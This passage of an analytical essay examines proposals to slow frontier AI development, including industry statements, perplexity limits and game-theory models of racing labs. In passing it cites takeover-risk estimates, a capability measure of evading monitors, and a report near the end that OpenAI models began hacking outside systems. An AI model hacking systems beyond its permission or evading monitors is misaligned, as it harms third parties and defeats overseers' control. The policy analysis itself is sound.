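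In 2019 it was reasonable to hope that trust would grow, because there were few frontier developers and much less money was at stake. The paper also points to technology workers who had already shown how much they cared about what they were building. It is cautious about the race itself, acknowledging that late entrants to a market often do better than the first. Seven years later, workers at the same companies still cared, but they no longer expected trust between companies to be enough.

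### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development, and that the world lacks the tools to slow it deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day, with 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. More people signed over the following days. The signers include Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and the chief scientist of Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement.

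Support was strong among senior people but weaker among the people below them. An early count that thezvi quotes, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, puts signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's workforce, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Musk's SpaceX, which now includes his AI company xAI, was missing.

The signatories did not ask anybody to slow down yet. As Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains, they wanted the option of a slowdown, with a neutral party to verify it and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Put as steps, the plan is:

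1. Washington backs the effort and other governments join it.
2. Engineers and officials build ways to measure how fast companies are moving and to check whether they have slowed.
3. Somebody decides that the time has come.
4. Every frontier developer slows down, and outsiders can see that it has.

This plan depends much less on companies' goodwill than the others do. An indifferent developer would slow down if the law required it and inspectors could tell whether it had. The plan depends instead on the goodwill of the US government, which must want the tools for safety and use them fairly for as long as they exist. Nolan gives some reason to doubt that it would. In the two months before the statement, the Trump administration had restricted and selectively released frontier models with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several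 weeks to comply with export controls. An indifferent government might support the tools while they kept the United States ahead, then lose interest when they began to slow the country down. An adversarial one could use them to hold back companies it disliked while it raced ahead with its own projects.

Another weak step is deciding when to start. Nate Soares of MIRI, whose critique thezvi reprints, thought the statement was "softpedaling". He compared the signatories to engineers who answer a serious dispute over whether a bridge will collapse by saying it could greatly improve commutes, though nothing is guaranteed. In his view, the phrase "address emerging risks" lets the public think of today's security breaches while signatories think of machines overrunning the planet. thezvi agrees that the wording is as ambiguous as possible, but defends it as necessary to get so many people to sign.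 Both may be right. A vague statement can show that many people want an option, but it does little to show when they would want to use it. Even if all the signatories mean well, the ambiguity may hide the sort of disagreement that kept Amodei from supporting a pause in 2023.

### Amodei's call and its critics

Amodei went further in September and called for a slowdown. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. ABC News reports that Altman quickly promised to let in outside evaluators too, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right".

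A plan that relies on outside evaluators needs goodwill from companies at the first step, when they let the evaluators in, unless a government compels them. The evaluators must then see enough and be free to tell others what they saw. Anthropic said it would offer them desks, badges and laptops. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that evaluators from several organisations would get access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would also monitor three quantities: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

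An early trial shows both how useful such access is and where it could fail. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers, which is plausible and a safety reason of a sort. METR had also secured the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that something is missing, but have to take METR's word for what it means. A company with something to hide could give the same reason for the same redactions. Whether this would hide the problem depends on whether METR had seen the damaging evidence before the company redacted it.

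Critics of pacing have attacked the motives of its proponents. thezvi mentions some who dismiss such efforts as profit-seeking or delusion, and others who see international tyranny in any groundwork for a deal. The charge of profit-seeking is a form of the worry about *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Some circumstantial evidence supports the charge. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the July statement, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for possible stock market debuts that autumn.

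The July statement would be hard to exploit for private gain, since it contained no rules that could favour anyone, and the 267 anonymous signatories gained no publicity from it. Amodei's September plan would be easier to exploit, because under it the US government might grant antitrust waivers so that companies could agree on safety standards and coordinate. Antitrust law exists largely because rivals who are allowed to agree on limits tend to choose limits that benefit themselves. Well-meaning companies could use a waiver to train more slowly and test more, but indifferent ones could use it to protect their lead from newcomers or keep prices up. Amodei's motives don't determine which would happen, because the waiver would cover every company in the group. It would be safer to limit the waiver to specific safety measures and have an official present when the companies meet.

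The other common objection is that pacing is naive about China. Axios reports that US companies and policymakers fear giving up the frontier to China, where models that anyone can download are catching up. This objection would be strong if the United States slowed down alone, but the July signatories asked for an international effort. Amodei wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones so that Chinese companies do not speed up while American ones slow down. He is hardly naive about Beijing. Willison notes that in July he warned about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States does.

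Amodei's distrust of China could make a deal with it harder to reach. In one essay he urges democracies to keep their lead by denying China advanced chips, and in another he urges them to seek China's cooperation. China's leaders could reasonably suspect that a slowdown is another way to keep them behind. Amodei could answer that being behind gives them a reason to accept a deal. An indifferent China might well accept one that it could verify and that did not keep it in second place. An adversarial China or United States would sign and then train in secret, and the other side's goodwill would not reveal it.

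### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested *perplexity* as a measure companies could use to set limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from large amounts of writing and code. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures the loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began resolving open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means that the next fragment of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely options.

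The common limits would set values of the loss that no company may go below until it has shown that its safeguards are good enough. Each company would measure its own models. Stephen Downes, who writes about education technology, dismissed OpenAI's principles as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a bit harsh, since the proposal includes a measurable quantity, but it will be fair if the companies never choose a number.

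Almost every step depends on goodwill, because each company enforces the rules on itself. All the frontier developers have to measure honestly, stop when they reach the limit, and judge their own safeguards strictly. They have to do this again at every new limit, with more money at stake each time.

In his reply, published on 4 December, Kaplan called the data a valuable contribution and released Anthropic's own loss curve, but he listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), describes them. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. A company can change the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. And a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

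The numbers in Kaplan's reply are good evidence for the first drawback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. Its o3 has a loss of about 0.902 and scores 149, while GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss, about 0.876, and scores only 137. An agreement among companies never to go below a loss of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

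An indifferent company could therefore obey the limit and put its effort into reinforcement learning. It would not have to lie, and it might end up with a more dangerous model than it would have built without the limit. An adversarial company would lie about the score, which would be easy. Under a limit, companies would want their loss to look high instead of low, so the simplest trick is to test the model on unusually difficult code. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so rivals could not compare absolute numbers or rerun the test to catch the trick.

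Kaplan wants companies to combine several measures, including overall capability, skill at evading monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. According to The Rupture Brief, he also mentions evaluators inside the companies, whom OpenAI had left out. More measures are harder to manipulate all at once, but some are hard to obtain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in another METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

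A different approach, described by Westover and Sheffield (2026) in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, is to limit the computing power that a company spends on making its models more capable. They assume that companies will relabel their work to escape the limit, so they would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress. The simplest definition would count everything a company does and would be almost impossible to dispute, but Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one because it leaves companies free to spend computing power on safety. This is a sensible design for an indifferent company, but it would not stop an adversarial company from using a data centre that nobody has counted.

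### Greenblatt's lettered plans

Readers of most plans have to infer how much goodwill the plans need, but Greenblatt sorts his by how much political will exists to deal with misaligned AI and how much time it can gain.

Plan A has strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. Plan C is the lead-then-slow plan, with its two to nine months. In Plan D, the company's leadership barely cares about safety, and a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power. Plan E has almost no dedicated effort, so the main task is to create political will. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's guesses, but the large gap shows that he thinks the risk depends heavily on who is willing to act.

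He thinks people should mostly work on making Plans C and D go better, rather than all working on Plan A. That makes the staff and leaders of AI companies very important. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had put odds on the same five plans while working on a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. He became more optimistic after the July statement, in response to both the statement and other evidence from the preceding two months, according to thezvi.

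Political will can exist without goodwill. A government could back Plan A because it fears its rivals' AI, and an indifferent government might keep to the agreement for ten years if the inspectors are good. Plan D requires much less political will, but the few people on its internal team must be benign, and their employer must at least tolerate them. An indifferent employer could take away the team's computing power when a product launch needs it, and an adversarial one could keep the team for show. Plan D may therefore be the most realistic plan on the list but still be easy to sabotage.

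### When any failed step sinks the plan

Critics sometimes object that a safety plan has too many necessary conditions. If a plan has five steps, each with an independent 80% chance of working, the whole plan works about one time in three. This is a fair warning, but anyone can make a plan look hopeless by dividing it into smaller steps. The steps are also often not independent. A leading developer that is benign enough to slow down is also more likely to use its power well, so multiplying the two chances as if they were independent makes the plan look worse than it is.

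The usual remedy is to prepare several plans, so that one can succeed if another fails. Three independent plans that each have a one-in-three chance of working give about a 70% chance that at least one works. But if all three need the same company to be benign, they can all fail together if it isn't. The table lists whose goodwill each plan needs. Amodei's call and the July statement are listed separately because they rely on different people.

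| Plan | Party that must be benign | Step that fails if it is indifferent | Step that fails if it is adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead, then slow down | The leading developer | Slowing down while a rival is close behind | Using its power in everyone's interest |
| The Charter's promise to assist | OpenAI and the rival it would help | OpenAI's judgement that a rival deserves help | Handing over help, if the rival only pretends to be careful |
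| Trust and shared norms | Most leading developers | Taking care when cutting corners pays better | Sharing research and opening up to oversight |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | The US government, and others that join | Using the tools when they slow its own side | Applying them fairly, and not training in secret |
| Amodei's call for pacing | Frontier developers, until a law compels them | Admitting evaluators, and using antitrust waivers only for safety | Letting evaluators see and report the damaging evidence |
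| Limits on perplexity | Every frontier developer | Holding back capability, not just the measured loss | Reporting the true score |

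## Would self-interested developers slow down anyway?

An indifferent developer has a selfish reason to be careful, since a bad enough AI disaster would ruin it too. It also has a selfish reason to get ahead, and slowing down may not prevent the disaster if its rival carries on. Game theory can show which reason is stronger, at least in simple cases.

### The racer's own losses

Suppose two firms each choose between racing and slowing down. If both slow down, each earns 6. If only one races, it takes most of the market and earns 9, leaving 1 for the other. If both race, they compete away much of the profit and earn 4 each. If one or both race, there is also a chance *p* of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, which multiplies each firm's expected earnings by 1 − *p*.

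With *p* at 10%, the expected payoffs are as follows (the firm's own payoff comes first, then its rival's):

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm paces** | 6, 6 | 0.9, 8.1 |
| **Firm races** | 8.1, 0.9 | 3.6, 3.6 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each firm does better by racing, whether its rival paces (8.1 against 6) or races (3.6 against 0.9), so both race and get 3.6 each, when they could have had 6 each if both had paced.

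With *p* at 50%, the same firms face a different game:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm paces** | 6, 6 | 0.5, 4.5 |
| **Firm races** | 4.5, 0.5 | 2, 2 |

Now each firm prefers to pace if the other paces (a payoff of 6 rather than 4.5), but still prefers to race if the other races. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*. It has two stable outcomes, one where both firms pace and one where both race, and both firms prefer the first.

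The switch happens when *p* passes one third, because 9(1 − *p*) then falls below 6. Only the racer's own losses affect this threshold. If the disaster killed a million bystanders without reducing either firm's earnings, *p* would drop out of the tables, and two firms indifferent to those deaths would race at any level of danger. Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a similar condition in a 2025 model of two players racing to build AGI. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), mutual restraint in their model becomes stable once the losses from misalignment risk exceed the first mover's advantage.

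Even in an assurance game, a firm's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pace. With *p* at 50%, the firm does better by pacing only if it thinks that likelihood is at least 50%. The threshold rises to 75% when *p* is 40% and falls to about 6% when *p* is 90%. Firms that are unsure of each other can therefore end up racing when both would rather not.

A model in which players copy whoever is doing well gives a similar result. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) describes a short race for a large prize in which a disaster wipes out the gains of those who took the risk. If ignoring safety makes development 1.5 times as fast, everyone is better off with safe development once the risk of disaster passes 33%, but unsafe development keeps spreading until the risk reaches 78%. From about 67%, a player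 whose rivals develop safely does best by developing safely too, so between 67% and 78% mistrust alone is enough to keep players racing. Unsafe development was much rarer in simulations where a few players had far more connections than the rest, which is somewhat reassuring for an industry with a few dominant companies.

Tan is much more pessimistic. In Tan's model, the race is already under way, the winner takes nearly everything, and a disaster ruins winner and loser alike. Each player faces that loss whatever it does, so the loss doesn't affect its decision to go ahead. Players therefore deploy AGI even when they expect the result to be worse than nothing, and a bigger potential disaster widens the range of conditions in which they do so. Tan also expects that smaller disasters won't work as warnings, because they leave the prize intact.

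The tables show the same effect, since racing against a rival that races yields four times as much as pacing at any value of *p*. But *p* cancels out only if the rival will go ahead regardless and a second racer adds no danger of its own. If the rival would stop when the firm stopped, the firm's choice does change the chance of disaster. Tan's result is therefore strongest near the end of a race, when neither side expects the other to stop.

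### What Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's teams know

Firms can also choose how much care to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early model of that choice. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so lowering safety by 0.1 helps a team as much as raising capability by 0.1. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

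A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. A firm that cares only about profit would have an *e* close to 1 in a winner-take-all market, even if it felt no hatred for its rivals, because it would earn no more from a rival's success than from a disaster.

The result that surprised Armstrong and his co-authors concerns information. For two teams and a μ of 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

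| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 25% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 30% |

A team may cut safety to compensate when it learns it is weak, or to stay in front when it sees a rival close behind. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so with full enmity (*e* = 1) a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster. In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. The right-hand column also includes an exception that Armstrong and colleagues point out, which is that knowing everyone's capability can be safer than teams knowing only their own when enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking.

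More teams usually make things worse. With five teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster is at least 70% whatever they know.

This result is an argument against letting outside evaluators publish how far each company has got, but it assumes that the teams choose their safety level once and can't react to each other. In a real race, a company can also use information about a rival to respond to what the rival does, which can reverse the result.

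### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that do react. The paper, published in September soon after Amodei's call for pacing, examines when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe speed without government intervention.

At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A *safety threshold*, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The *hazard*, the rate at which a disaster arrives, stays the same or rises as that firm moves further above the threshold.

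A disaster ends both firms' profits for good, and the firms count no other harm from it. Until then, each firm earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. So α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so equal progress by both firms raises both their profits. The firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

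The model has three regions. When the hazard is low, only racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by being the only one to change its behaviour. When the hazard is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria. When the hazard is high, pacing is an equilibrium but always racing is not. In the pacing equilibrium, firms that are level at the threshold both move forward at *g*, the fastest speed that safety allows.

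To see where the boundaries come from, start with two firms tied at the threshold and compare two futures:

1. If both pace forever, both capabilities grow at speed *g*, so profits grow at rate *g*(α − β) with no danger. Per unit of current profit, this is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)).
2. If both race forever, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but a disaster may end them. With a constant hazard λ, this is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ). When the hazard varies, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would give the same value, which they call the *effective hazard*.
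3. Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger than the one for racing, so when *r* − *g*(α − β) ≤ *r* − (α − β) + λ. This simplifies to λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

If *g* = 0.5, α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and *r* = 0.3, the condition becomes λ ≥ 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1 per unit of time. Pacing is worth 5. Racing is worth about 6.7 if the effective hazard is 0.05, exactly 5 if it is 0.1, and about 3.3 if it is 0.2. If the unit of time were a year, a constant hazard of 0.1 would mean about a 9.5% chance of disaster each year.

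Even if both firms prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing, pacing may not be an equilibrium, because each firm chooses alone. In the prisoner's dilemma above, both firms have this preference and still race.

Fudenberg and Koh prove where the equilibria lie. The pacing equilibrium exists when the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), and the racing equilibrium when it is at most (1 − *g*)α. With the numbers above, the cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.25:

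| Effective hazard | Always racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Equilibrium | Not sustainable |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above 0.25 | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

The lower cutoff matches the simple comparison because each firm sees the other's capability immediately. If one firm breaks away, its rival immediately races too, so the first firm never gets the lead that makes cheating tempting in a prisoner's dilemma. It gets only mutual racing, which is worth less than what it gave up.

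The upper cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone loses growth of α, while each firm loses only α − β if both slow down. If two firms are tied and one always races, the other gains no safety by slowing down, because its rival becomes the new frontier. A firm slightly ahead can hold at the threshold and stay safe until its rival catches up, but the loss of its lead outweighs that safety unless the hazard is above 0.25. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where the hazard is between the cutoffs, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by waiting and 0.3448 by racing, so it races.

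Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like the assurance game. Each needs to expect the other to pace before it will do so itself, even though neither needs to care about anyone else. Public calls for pacing could therefore help even if every company that supports them is indifferent to others, because they change what rivals expect of one another. Below 0.1, such calls would achieve nothing, because both firms would rather race.

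In the model, faster safety research makes racing less dangerous, but it also makes pacing easier to sustain because a firm that paces gives up less growth. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.04 and 0.1 if the hazard above the threshold is constant. Patience also makes pacing easier to sustain when the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangers it would meet later in a race. Fierce rivalry has a mixed effect. If β were 0.45, racing together would bring so little extra profit that the lower cutoff would fall to 0.025. The upper cutoff would stay at 0.25, however, and firms could get stuck in a race that hardly benefits either of them.

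If capabilities are already far above the threshold, the leader races forever even in the pacing equilibrium, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. An industry that wants to rely on self-interest should therefore start pacing early. The model does not assume goodwill, but pacing would hold under more conditions if firms gave some weight to the harm to society.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

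### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

So far the two firms have seen each other's progress immediately. Real companies use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it. A model becomes visible, earns money and creates danger only once it is deployed.

If a firm starts racing in secret, it now has *L* units of time before its rival notices. By then it is *L*(1 − *g*) further ahead, and since nobody can go faster than speed 1, the rival cannot close the gap unless the firm slows down. The rival can still threaten to race in response, but its response would come too late to take the lead away.

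With the same numbers as before and a constant hazard of 0.15 above the threshold, the formula allows pacing only if the lag is at most 1.8 units of time. At that limit, the cheat earns about 31% more with its lead than it would if its rival had kept level. With a hazard of 0.2, pacing is possible with a lag of up to 4.6. It is possible with any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff of 0.25, but not even with a very short lag if the hazard is below 0.1.

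Firms may therefore gain from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through an embedded evaluator such as METR. A self-interested company could accept evaluators in its own offices in order to get them into its rivals' offices. This is a better reason to expect companies to admit evaluators than good intentions alone, but it applies only to companies that would rather keep pace with rivals than race them.

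This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that information adds to the danger. The results differ because their teams learn how close the race is and then make a single choice, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching and can answer a rival's acceleration with their own. Publishing capabilities would therefore be risky where companies can respond only by cutting safety, and useful where they have already begun to pace. All of this assumes that the evaluator's findings are accurate, which is a separate problem when a party sets out to deceive.

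### How people and language models played the race

Real people may not behave like the firms in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 of the people they recruited online. Participants played in pairs as companies in a technology race. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately.

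The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points. A winner who had chosen Unsafe might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

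Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted in advance that a 90% maximum would make people more careful than a 60% one, but it did not. Their other advance prediction, that people's general appetite for risk would matter, also failed.

Some of the heavy risk-taking at a 90% maximum risk was sensible, though it looks reckless. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Unsafe would expect about 7 points each, compared with 59 each if both always chose Safe. But if a player's opponent always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice would give that player a small lead, which was enough to win the whole prize. The risk of a setback was only 10%, so the player would expect about 99 points.

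The study's more interesting findings came from exploring the data afterwards, so they are weaker evidence. People were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had just done so, with odds about 2.4 times as high in one analysis. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. After both players had chosen Safe, a player who was ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in the others.

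If the first finding holds up, it is partly encouraging for pacing, which relies on the threat that people will answer Unsafe with Unsafe. But the same behaviour means that one careless move can start a race. The experiment can't show how people respond to a shared catastrophe, because a setback hurt only the winner who suffered it. Players with a few pounds at stake may also behave differently from company boards.

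In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People averaged 56%, but individuals varied widely, while most of the models used a narrow range of strategies.

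It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. In other tests, changing the labels for the two choices or the story around them changed how a model played, though the game stayed the same. These results are a poor guide to how a company would behave and a reason not to use a language model in place of a rival when testing a safety plan.

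### How strong the prize has to be

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan asks how much faster rival labs develop AI than they would under a common rule. Gan models three labs during the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

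In the main scenario, three racing labs devote 50% of their computing power to capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same share for all three to maximise their joint profits, without considering the public, they would devote 0.06% and take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. Even purely selfish labs would therefore want to take nearly four times as long, if something could bind all of them to it.

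Gan explains the gap by comparing how much safety labs require in return for one more month of delay. A racing lab requires a cut of 8.3 percentage points in cumulative hazard, the total danger over the whole period, while labs under the common rule would require only 0.25. Of the 8.3 points, 7.5 come from the prize, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the danger it creates, and 0.25 from ordinary impatience.

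Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and assumes the 50% share. Gan then calculates how valuable a head start must be to make such a fast race rational, so these figures do not predict that labs will race. A one-year lead would have to multiply a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. That seems plausible for a market like this one, but nobody has measured it. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. Removing the prize alone then closes 69% of the gap, compared with 91% in the main scenario.

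One lab slowing down alone achieves little. If a single lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Gan also applies the model to the White House's voluntary accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed and so leaves the incentive to race in place.

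In Gan's model, each lab fixes one research share for the whole period, so it cannot deter a rival by threatening to speed up in response. Such threats sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Gan's racing result is therefore too pessimistic if labs can watch one another closely, but about right if they can't.

Gan's most surprising result is that if every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all three would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone enforcing it. Scott Alexander's worry about open publication still stands, because Gan assumes that every lab knows how dangerous the work is. A Dr. Amoral who ignores the danger would not slow down just because he had lost the chance to get ahead. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the same publications.

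### The sincere optimist

All these models give the players the same view of the danger. Real developers disagree about it, and a firm that believes the danger is low will race even if it means no harm.

The estimates that Gan collects vary widely. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, development at full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Samotsvety Forecasting gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%. These figures describe different events over different periods, so they are not directly comparable, but a company could pick any of them in good faith.

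Suppose one firm puts the chance of disaster from racing at 10% and the other at 50%. The optimistic firm faces the payoffs in the first table at the start of this section, so it races whatever its rival does. The worried firm faces those in the second table and would prefer to pace if its rival did. But it knows the optimist will race, and it estimates that racing then yields 2 and pacing 0.5, so it races too. Neither firm has behaved badly by its own standards, but the less worried firm's estimate has led both to race.

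An optimistic firm may still support a binding agreement. In the first table, it values mutual pacing at 6 and mutual racing at 3.6, so it should welcome a rule that holds both firms back. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, with the numbers used earlier, a firm that puts the effective hazard at 0.05 values mutual racing at 6.7 and mutual pacing at 5, so it would reject even a perfectly enforced deal. It matters a great deal why a company resists pacing, because inspections can ease its distrust of rivals but won't change its mind if it thinks there is little to fear.

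Even a benevolent firm won't necessarily slow down, because if it thinks the danger is close to zero, it expects almost no harm from going fast. It may also believe that each year of delay leads to deaths that better medicine would have prevented, in which case it could race harder than a firm that cares only about money.

Outsiders can't easily tell a sincerely optimistic firm from an indifferent one that finds optimism convenient, and people inside the firm may not be sure which describes them. One useful test is whether the company will say in advance what evidence would make it slow down. A sincerely optimistic firm has little to lose by answering, because it doesn't expect that evidence to appear.

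Better evidence about the danger is the natural way to correct an honest mistake, but it may come late. A penalty works sooner because it doesn't require anyone to change their mind. In the first table, a fine of more than 2.1 for racing would make the optimist pace whenever it expected its rival to pace, and a fine of more than 2.7 would make it pace whatever its rival did.

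## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

Leading AI companies have made many voluntary commitments since 2023, and they have kept some, missed others and rewritten several. These commitments lack the fines that can slow down even a company that sees little danger. A company keeps a voluntary commitment because it cares about the result, because it gives up little by doing so, or because breaking it would be embarrassing.

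Companies may break a promise out of bad faith, indifference or competitive pressure, so a lapse alone doesn't show which kind of company made it. A company acting in bad faith never meant to comply and will usually hide what it is doing. An indifferent company neglects even easy promises once nobody is checking. A company under competitive pressure tends to keep the easy promises, drop the demanding ones and ask for rules that also bind its rivals. If the promise was vague, the company and its critics can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether it complied.

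### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists eight commitments. The companies promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and have outsiders do the same. They also promised to share information about risks, reward people who reported flaws, and protect their *model weights*, the learned numbers that anyone with a copy could use to run the model. Finally, they promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, study the risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

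In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how far the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They turned the wording of the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored every company on each one. One indicator covers programmes for detecting insider threats, and another covers whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. They gave a company the point only if they found one of its own public documents, available by the end of 2024, showing that it had done what the indicator described. They ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis.

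OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 52%. At least one company got full marks on six of the eight commitments, so most of the list was achievable. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon), and each scored at least 60%. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

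These scores measure disclosure, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it gets the same zero as one that broke it. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good security reasons for not describing how it guards its weights. The scores can also be too high, because a company can publish an excellent policy and then ignore it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that executives at OpenAI, the top scorer, had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

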